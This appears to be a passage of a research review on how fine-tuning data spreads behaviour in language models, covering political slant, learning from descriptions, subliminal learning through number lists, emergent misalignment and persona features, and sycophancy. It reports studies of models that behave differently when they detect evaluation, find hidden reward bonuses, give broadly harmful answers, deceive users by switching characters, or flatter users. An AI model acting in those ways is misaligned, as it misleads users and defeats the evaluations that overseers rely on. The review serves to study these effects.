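In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used training data closer to what a company might choose than old bird names are. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. The right-leaning answers, for example, emphasised free markets and fiscal restraint. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and had a language model judge how far GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects had moved to the left or right.

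| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects (positive is leftward) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning practical finance | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning practical finance | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.15 |

The models' answers also shifted on criminal justice, the environment, and even everyday topics such as holidays and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. When asked open-ended questions about various groups of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 never did. The left-leaning model also became more extreme. Its extremity score on questions designed to draw out hard-left views rose from 0.11 before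 training to 0.37 after.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning caused significant shifts on a popular political questionnaire regardless of the content of the data, so a shift alone does not show that the data's political slant caused it. Even Graham and colleagues' balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. But a general disturbance from fine-tuning would not push the model in opposite directions depending on the slant of the answers, so the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning models is better evidence of the slant's effect than either model's distance from the original. The pattern also held in a multiple-choice test that needed no judge.

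Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. On economics, the prompt reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, it usually produced a much smaller shift in the same direction, and it did not produce the extreme answers. They conclude that prompting is an easy way to preview the direction of the spread but not its size. Part of the gap may be because the prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning used 200.

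Some of the spread looks more like word association than a worldview. Models trained on right-leaning answers more often chose to turn right at a fork or stir clockwise, and the left-trained models did the opposite. In a separate experiment on tone, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content. After training on these, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58.

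The effect was smaller in the open model Gemma 3, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. In their conference slides, Graham and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism, though the models seem to take on specific characters suggested by the data rather than becoming uniformly right-wing.

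A model may not pick up the character that researchers expect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested whether models trained to favour coastal or southern American teams would shift towards the politics of those regions. Both models' political answers changed, but in much the same way and in no clear partisan direction. The original model usually denied having opinions, while the training data consisted entirely of firm ones, so the fine-tuned models may mainly have learned to express opinions.

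*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can predict such effects. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for data sets that resemble ordinary fine-tuning data but change behaviour elsewhere, and collected 6,575 of them. In 63 percent of trials, machine-learning researchers who examined 64 data sets correctly identified a behaviour that the data would induce, where guessing would score 50 percent. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same sets. The search favoured data whose effects are hard to predict, so people may do better on ordinary data. The language model's score suggests that the examples often contain clues that people miss. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a set of business-skills data had made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest.

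### Acting on a description

Training data can also change a model's behaviour by describing the new behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including the statement that one called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models questions in English, with a prompt that named Pangolin but did not mention German.

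The largest GPT-3 model followed the descriptions 17 percent of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, up from about 2 percent before fine-tuning. Some failures came from missing knowledge, such as the country telephone codes that one chatbot was supposed to give. The method depended on varied training text. It worked with 300 paraphrases of each description, but with 300 identical copies the score never exceeded 6 percent, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring.

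In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine information from two documents. The best average score was 9 percent, although with one wording of the prompt GPT-3 models answered in German on most questions. The models also missed inferences that a person would find trivial. For example, after training on a sentence stating that a certain man was mayor of a town in 2014, a model was no more likely to give his name when completing a sentence about who the town's mayor was that year.

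Training a model on descriptions can also affect which rewards it later finds through reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small LLaMA model for positive film reviews and added a much larger, unannounced bonus for writing in German. After 500 steps, a model already trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88 percent of the time, while a model trained on the same material without those descriptions never found the bonus. Some later reward-hacking experiments also trained models on descriptions before reinforcement learning.

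In a more recent experiment, researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied an evaluation. Marks and colleagues, who cite this experiment by other researchers, treat both such descriptions and old bird names as evidence about the assistant's character.

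### Numbers from a model that likes owls

In the experiments so far, the connection between the training text and the new behaviour is visible in hindsight. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect with no visible connection, which they called subliminal learning, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Students of misaligned teachers also gave more misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. GPT-4o was both teacher and student in the earlier "evil numbers" experiment, so subliminal learning may have caused some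 of that effect too.

The effect was strong when teacher and student started as the same model. A toy network with two adjustable parameters, a and b, shows why. Suppose its answer to number prompts is a + b, its liking for owls is a, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its answer to number prompts from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting point, trained only to answer 1 to number prompts, adjusts both parameters equally and ends with 0.5 for each. Its liking for owls rises to 0.5 without any training on owls. If the student were a different model, whose answer to number prompts was b − a, the same training would lower its liking for owls to −0.5.

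Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same start in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. For squared error and small changes, the reasoning is short. Let v be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the student's training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by Jv, and the student's first step is in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

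v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first training step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever prompts it trains on. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the student has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of the experiment without language. The teacher is a network that learns to classify handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that aren't used for classification and change during training only because they share internal layers with the classification outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher learns to copy these extra outputs on images of random noise. The student gets better at recognising digits without training on any digit images or labels.

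In language models, the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting point. Tang and colleagues trained many teacher-student pairs from the Pythia family of small base models and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The gains in the table are increases in the probability of naming that animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
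|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer survived even between Pythia and a different architecture, but it was far weaker than within one model.

### Why meaning cannot explain it

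Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested to Scientific American that hints about owls might have remained in the numbers. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not distinguish the lists associated with different traits better than chance.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested the suspicion more directly. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If learned associations like this transmitted the preference, damaging them should weaken the transfer. The researchers added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Instead, the change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They take this as strong evidence that accidental connections in the network play a key role,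 though they don't claim to have ruled out other causes.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers, so no teacher model could have hidden a meaning in the data. They calculated which numbers nudged a model towards naming a given animal. Leaving selected numbers out of the training loss changed the animal the model named as its favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random seeds. These results are preliminary.

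The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's number lists with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier work with chat models found that related changes, such as shuffling the numbers, largely eliminated the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers acquires nearly the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer.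 The account also predicts which preferences transfer. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the corresponding direction to an untrained model did not make it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at intermediate sizes of the added LoRA matrices and vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended heavily on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the 9 percent before training. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters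 of a Pythia model.

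## Measurements inside models, and rival explanations of the spread

In the number experiments, a single direction in a model's activations carried a liking for cats from teacher to student. Researchers have looked for similar directions behind emergent misalignment, to learn why training on insecure code or bad medical advice leads to harmful behavior on other subjects. The training may bring out a character that the model learned in pretraining, or a broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. Related concepts may overlap inside the network, so that training on one shifts the others. Another possibility is that the harm depends mainly on how closely a new prompt resembles the training data.

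### Finding a direction and testing it

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change to that list. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe a simple way to find the direction for a trait, which they adapted from work by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). They prompt a model to be evil in one set of replies and harmless in another. A second model discards replies that make no sense or fail to show the intended trait. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations h in the two groups:

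v = average h over evil replies − average h over harmless replies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers can automate the procedure because it needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

A vector found this way might accompany evil replies without contributing to them. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running:

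Adding: h becomes h + c × v

Removing: h becomes h − (h · v / |v|²) × v

Suppose an activation h has only two numbers, (3, 5), and the direction v is (2, 0). Adding v once gives (5, 5). Removing v gives (0, 5), which zeroes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting v twice gives (−1, 5), which goes past zero, so steering a model away from a direction differs from removing it. If adding v makes the trait more common and removing v makes it rarer, while random directions do neither, then v affects the trait.

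A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a trait first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers name a dictionary entry, called a feature, by reading the texts on which it is most active.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues explain the spread with what they call the persona selection model. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires modeling the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict a training example's effect, one asks what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more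 like that person on every subject.

Betley and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the old bird names. Marks and colleagues published it after those results, so the results confirm it only weakly, although the idea that language models simulate characters is several years older.

Measurements inside models are a more independent test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They recorded which features had become more active on 44 test prompts and steered the original model with the top 1,000.

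The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and was also active on prompts that try to make a chatbot play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Among the models they tested, the increase in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

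The feature also rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues later found misaligned answers with the same proportion of bad examples by adding a coding cue to the questions. The two studies used different data and scoring, but the feature may have reflected a change that questions without the cue did not reveal.

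Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a full example answer, so they suggest that training uses a representation the model already has. References to a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared in the rewarded model's private reasoning.

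"Toxic persona" is too simple a description of the whole effect. Several of the ten strongest features concern sarcasm, and others concern understatement or fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. If a character explains the effect, it seems to be a blend whose proportions depend on the training data.

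According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues' persona vector for a trait such as evil becomes more active both when a prompt asks for the trait and when fine-tuning instils it. This supports the idea that fine-tuning selects something a prompt could also have selected.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four of these vectors in successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They found usable vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour. The direction changed as training continued, since at the first version that allowed a measurement, the cosine similarity to the final vector was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so characters do not all become available at once.

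### Removing the subspace before the harm appears

Most of this evidence comes from models that were already misaligned, so a feature found in them could be a consequence of the training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by identifying the feature to study before any such training, in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, any difference in activations came from how the prompt described the speaker.

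For each of four domains, including code and medicine, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. These directions span a subspace, just as two directions span a plane. Measured as an average squared cosine, the overlap between two random subspaces of this size in a 5,120-dimensional space is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The four domains' subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average. They also lay mostly outside a subspace built the same way for writing style.

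Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added it to the model without fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the untouched model, at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

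At least 98 percent of the answers stayed coherent at all five strengths, and a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. This is the strongest causal evidence for the persona explanation, because the subspace existed before the harmful training and had an effect in both directions.

But removing the subspace also reduced adherence to the trained task, giving reckless advice, from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have blocked the harmful effect of training entirely instead of limiting it to the trained subject. Nadaf did not test whether the resulting model could still depict a bad character on request, and acknowledges that the removal might have destroyed that ability. The subspace also overlaps with a direction for behaving as an assistant, although the result held after Nadaf excluded that direction.

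The random subspace is also an imperfect control. It had the same number of dimensions, but Nadaf did not match it for how much of the model's activity it carried. Removing a subspace that carries more activity could do more damage, regardless of what it represents. The answers did remain fluent, which is evidence against severe damage.

Nadaf also compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code requested for teaching. The insecure version pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers, and the difference was about 7 percent of the push common to both. This fits the idea that training responds to the implied intent. But a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model further in that direction than either, so most of the early movement is unrelated to malicious intent.

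### What steering experiments cannot establish

Adding a direction to a model shows what that direction can do, which may differ from what fine-tuning did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models that they had also fine-tuned on harmful advice. Steering with one feature raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 62 percent, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35 percent. The features that fine-tuning had shifted most did not tend to have the strongest steering effects in any of the models. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to suppress it. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not realign fine-tuned models across subjects.

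The choice of features still mattered. Vetter and colleagues tested 50 features per model, picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. In the three models for which they give figures, the random features averaged at most 0.2 percent coherent misalignment at their best strength, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the features chosen by meaning.

Even if removing a direction reduces a behaviour, other directions may also produce it. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by about a third. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or the removal may work less well after training. Nadaf reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

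Suppressing a persona can raise or lower misalignment, depending on how it is done. In a 2026 study that Nadaf summarises, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that the steering pushed the model past zero and training overcompensated. Removing the direction in other runs reduced misalignment. The increase comes from a single training run per condition.

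Steering also provides little evidence about where a direction came from. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a finished assistant, so post-training could have created or sharpened it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their features and found many stories about villains and domination. These matches do not prove that the model learned the features from similar documents.

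Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned on the human-written documents, which did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised misalignment to as much as 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing caused the difference.

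Another study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), points to the format. Models trained on the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum became broadly misaligned, so machine phrasing is unnecessary when the text already consists of questions and answers. The most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, though less, so general damage from fine-tuning may account for part of the effect.

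### Behaviour that no character would show

Marks and colleagues list evidence that complicates their account. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned privately that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. People on the internet rarely contradict themselves this way about simple facts. The account also fits poorly with the fact that meaningless strings can make a model comply with harmful requests, since no character would find them persuasive.

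They reply that the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly, like an author who gives a character a false belief by mistake. They propose that the strings work because researchers optimise them to make a reply open with words such as "Sure, here's", and a model that has started to comply will predict that the Assistant continues. Researchers could test this by supplying the opening without the string. In general, though, the reply makes the persona account harder to refute. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a character and strange behaviour counts as poor execution, its proponents need to specify in advance which to expect.

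Marks and colleagues also warn that the internal evidence may be biased. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers would tend to find the ones from pretraining.

They leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency, meaning preferences about outcomes and actions taken to bring them about. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims itself. On the opposite view, often illustrated by a monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant.

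On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism may choose between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it may learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, so that the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss. The user would give the Assistant a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The preference therefore came from post-training, even though it appeared in text written in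 the user's voice. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the simulation of other speakers, or the network may have acquired the preference itself. Marks and colleagues consider both possible, and steering the Assistant's traits would not show which explanation is right.

### The general solution is easier to learn

The persona account assumes that a model will change its character more readily than it will learn an exception for one subject. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) addressed this assumption in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency (how large a change to the parameters is needed to fit the data) and stability (how well the fit survives disturbance of the parameters). To keep the harm narrow, Soligo and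 colleagues had to add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which discouraged the trained model from changing its answers on other subjects.

A toy model shows how efficiency could lead to broad change. Suppose that training can adjust a general setting a, which affects every subject, and a medical setting b, which affects only medicine. Harmfulness in medical answers is 2a + b, both settings start at 0, and fitting the training data requires a value of 1. Gradient descent moves a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Medical answers then fit the data exactly, but harmfulness on other subjects, 2a, has risen to 0.8. A strong penalty on changing answers in other subjects holds a near 0, so b must rise to about 1, which puts the settings more than twice as far from their starting point. The example needs no character to produce broad change, only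 a general setting that has more effect per unit of change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, which can lead training to different solutions. No run fitted the data equally well and behaved substantially better elsewhere. Apparent differences shrank to about 2 to 5 points out of 100 on larger sets of questions. This is modest support, because all the schedules may have led to much the same solution.

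The best objection is that efficiency and stability describe the solution that training finds, but do not explain why a general solution is easy for one network and not for another. Domingues and colleagues found large shifts in some models and almost none in Qwen3.8-27B. Nadaf proposes that the persona subspace makes the general solution easy. If so, the two accounts are complementary.

Efficiency also depends on what else is in the data. Mixing in good recipes kept most of the harm from the poisoned fish recipes to topics close to fishing, without any explicit penalty, because a model that became harmful everywhere would have fitted the good recipes badly.

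### Overlapping features

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the spread through the geometry of features. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions for these concepts cannot all be at right angles. In a plane, for instance, only two directions can be perpendicular, so a third must overlap with at least one of them.

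If the directions for "careless medical advice" and "hostility" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, training that pushes activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.6 units along the second, even if no training example is hostile. At a similarity of 0.05, the side effect would be small. Vetter and colleagues summarise the main finding by saying that misalignment tends to arise from data whose features lie close to toxic features. Minegishi and colleagues also used this closeness to filter fine-tuning data.

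According to Nadaf, features lie close together because their concepts occur together in pretraining text. This makes the account similar to the persona explanation, since villains in stories often both deceive people and give dangerous advice. The accounts differ when two concepts lie close together but no character connects them. Feature overlap better explains Graham and colleagues' finding that training on right-leaning economics made GPT-4.1 more likely to turn right at a fork.

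The main objection, from Nadaf, is that Minegishi and colleagues offer their derivation as an intuition and did not measure the gradients that supposedly spill from one feature to another. They also assume that the same dictionary of features describes the model before and after fine-tuning. A correlation between closeness and misalignment could have other causes, for example that data close to toxic features are more harmful.

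### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that the spread can be explained without an evil persona. Their main evidence is that, after fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful replies, with a correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already getting more harmful replies.

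Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found independent, weaker support. In their study, activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between prompts in later alignment scores. They scored prompts individually, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over groups.

Prompts near the medical, financial and sports training sets were also more open-ended, which may partly explain why closeness appeared to matter. A request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence. Open-endedness cannot explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no link between it and closeness.

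Distance also fails to predict the effects of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changed their meaning. Harmfulness scores for the same question then differed by 50 to 75 points out of 100 on average. Changes in distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A more detailed direction did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but Li and colleagues had fitted it to the harmfulness of answers from already fine-tuned models. It therefore lacks the distance measure's main advantage of needing only the original model.

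Changing the format of the training data is a more direct test because it is an intervention. Li and colleagues take the drop of about half after rewriting as evidence that closeness to the test questions matters. But the rewriting may also change what an example implies about the speaker, and an explanation based on that change predicts a drop too. Telling a worried person a false rule about blood donation suggests indifference to that person, while a function that returns the wrong value may be an ordinary bug.

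### Where personas and distance conflict

Li and colleagues' strongest argument against a shared misalignment direction comes from comparing models trained on different data. For each model, they computed the direction that separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones, then measured the cosine similarity between the directions.

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
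| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

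Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that misalignment directions from different data sets converge, with similarities mostly above 0.8. They used the medical, financial and sports advice data sets, and their result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding of high similarity between data sets written as advice or conversation. The claim of one universal direction fails only when the comparison includes code.

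Nadaf's removal experiment does not contradict this either, because its harmful training data was also advice. Nadaf's fine-tuning on insecure code produced few misaligned answers, and no more than the teaching version did. The subspace covers code, but it came from prompts about reckless and cautious speakers. It shows that the original model represents such speakers similarly across subjects, but not whether training on code moves the model along those directions.

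Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a separate mechanism for code. In GPT-4o, steering away from the same feature reduced misalignment both in the models trained on advice and in the one trained on insecure code. But a single feature is a narrower measurement than an average difference between answers, so two models can share a persona component even if the similarity between their whole directions is low. Suppose code training shifts a model by 1 unit towards malice and 5 towards writing code, and advice training shifts it by 1 towards malice and 1 towards giving advice. The cosine similarity between the two shifts is only 0.14, although both include the same shift towards malice.

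Another of Li and colleagues' results fits less well with a shared component. Removing the medical model's direction from that model lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised misalignment to 15.3 percent. If both directions contained the same malice, removing either should have lowered misalignment. Li and colleagues did not compare these results with removing a random direction, so the rise might be a side effect of disturbing the model at that layer.

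The accounts do conflict over whether fine-tuning switches the model to a generally evil character. Such a character should be about as harmful far from the training data as close to it. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. The correlation with the instruction varied widely, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, where the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Even so, the steady decline in harm with distance after fine-tuning counts against a complete switch.

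Marks and colleagues make the weaker claim that training raises the weight of some characters and lowers that of others. If the prompt also affects those weights, a malicious character could dominate on prompts close to the training data and have less influence on prompts further from it. This version is compatible with the distance results, but it would not have predicted them without a rule for how the weights depend on the prompt.

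The distance between training and test prompts does not explain what spreads. Good and bad answers to the same medical questions share the same training prompts, so the distance to any test prompt is the same, but only the bad answers cause misalignment. Distance also does not explain why training on code with security holes leads to hostility in answers that contain no code. A full explanation must also identify what the answers have in common, whether that is a character or overlapping features.

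A direct test would be to choose a persona feature in the original model, fine-tune copies of the model on the same content written either as code or as advice, and measure the feature's activity on prompts at many distances. If harm varied with the feature's activity and distance had no additional effect, the persona would explain the decline. If harm still varied with distance among prompts with equal feature activity, the persona account would be missing a cause.

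## Comparing training stages to find where sycophancy comes from

Researchers compare copies of one model saved before and after each training stage to learn which stage produced a behaviour. They have done this most thoroughly for sycophancy, which became widely known in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model may match a user's stated opinion, for example by giving a conservative answer to someone who has described themselves as conservative. It may give up a correct answer when the user objects. It may also reassure users or approve of what they did when a candid adviser would not, which is called social sycophancy.

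A model that often does one of these does not necessarily do the others. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven commercial models judge whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. A simulated user then either stated the opposite verdict or only questioned the answer. Models sometimes change their answers when asked again, so the researchers subtracted how often this happened in the same conversation without the user's remark. A fairly confident contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini switch 38 percentage points more often, but a mild challenge added only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

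### Models and people on the same questions

To show that models are more sycophantic than people, researchers have to ask both the same questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Human replies did so 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher on average. In context, this means percentage points, since The Decoder describes the models as 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The average model therefore endorsed the user's action about 87 percent of the time.

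That rate counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model gave about 885 of these, so the comparison covers less than a third of the requests.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was set at zero. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. If a fifth of the commenters on a typical post took the poster's side, a perfect copy of the commenters would do so 20 percent of the time. The 51 percent therefore measures disagreement with the majority verdict and overstates how far the models are from an ordinary commenter.

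Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, had earlier compared eight models with people on more specific habits:

| Habit in replies to requests for advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

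A few errors by the judge model can't explain gaps this large, since it agreed with human annotators on at least 83 percent of the replies they checked. The human baseline is a greater limitation. In the preprint of the *Science* study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that their human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, and probably reflect American norms. A popular reply to a stranger may well be blunter than a friend's. The comparison shows that models differ from this kind of adviser, but pretraining data also contain text from support groups, customer service and polite letters. The base model is the natural place to check whether assistants depart from their data as a whole.

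### The early dispute over base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with clear views, followed by a question with two answers. Large models strongly tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views, even before any preference training, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

The result was puzzling for a model trained only to predict text. The prompt labelled the speakers as a human and an assistant, but nothing in it suggested that the assistant was agreeable. A calibrated model should therefore have spread its probability over many kinds of assistant.

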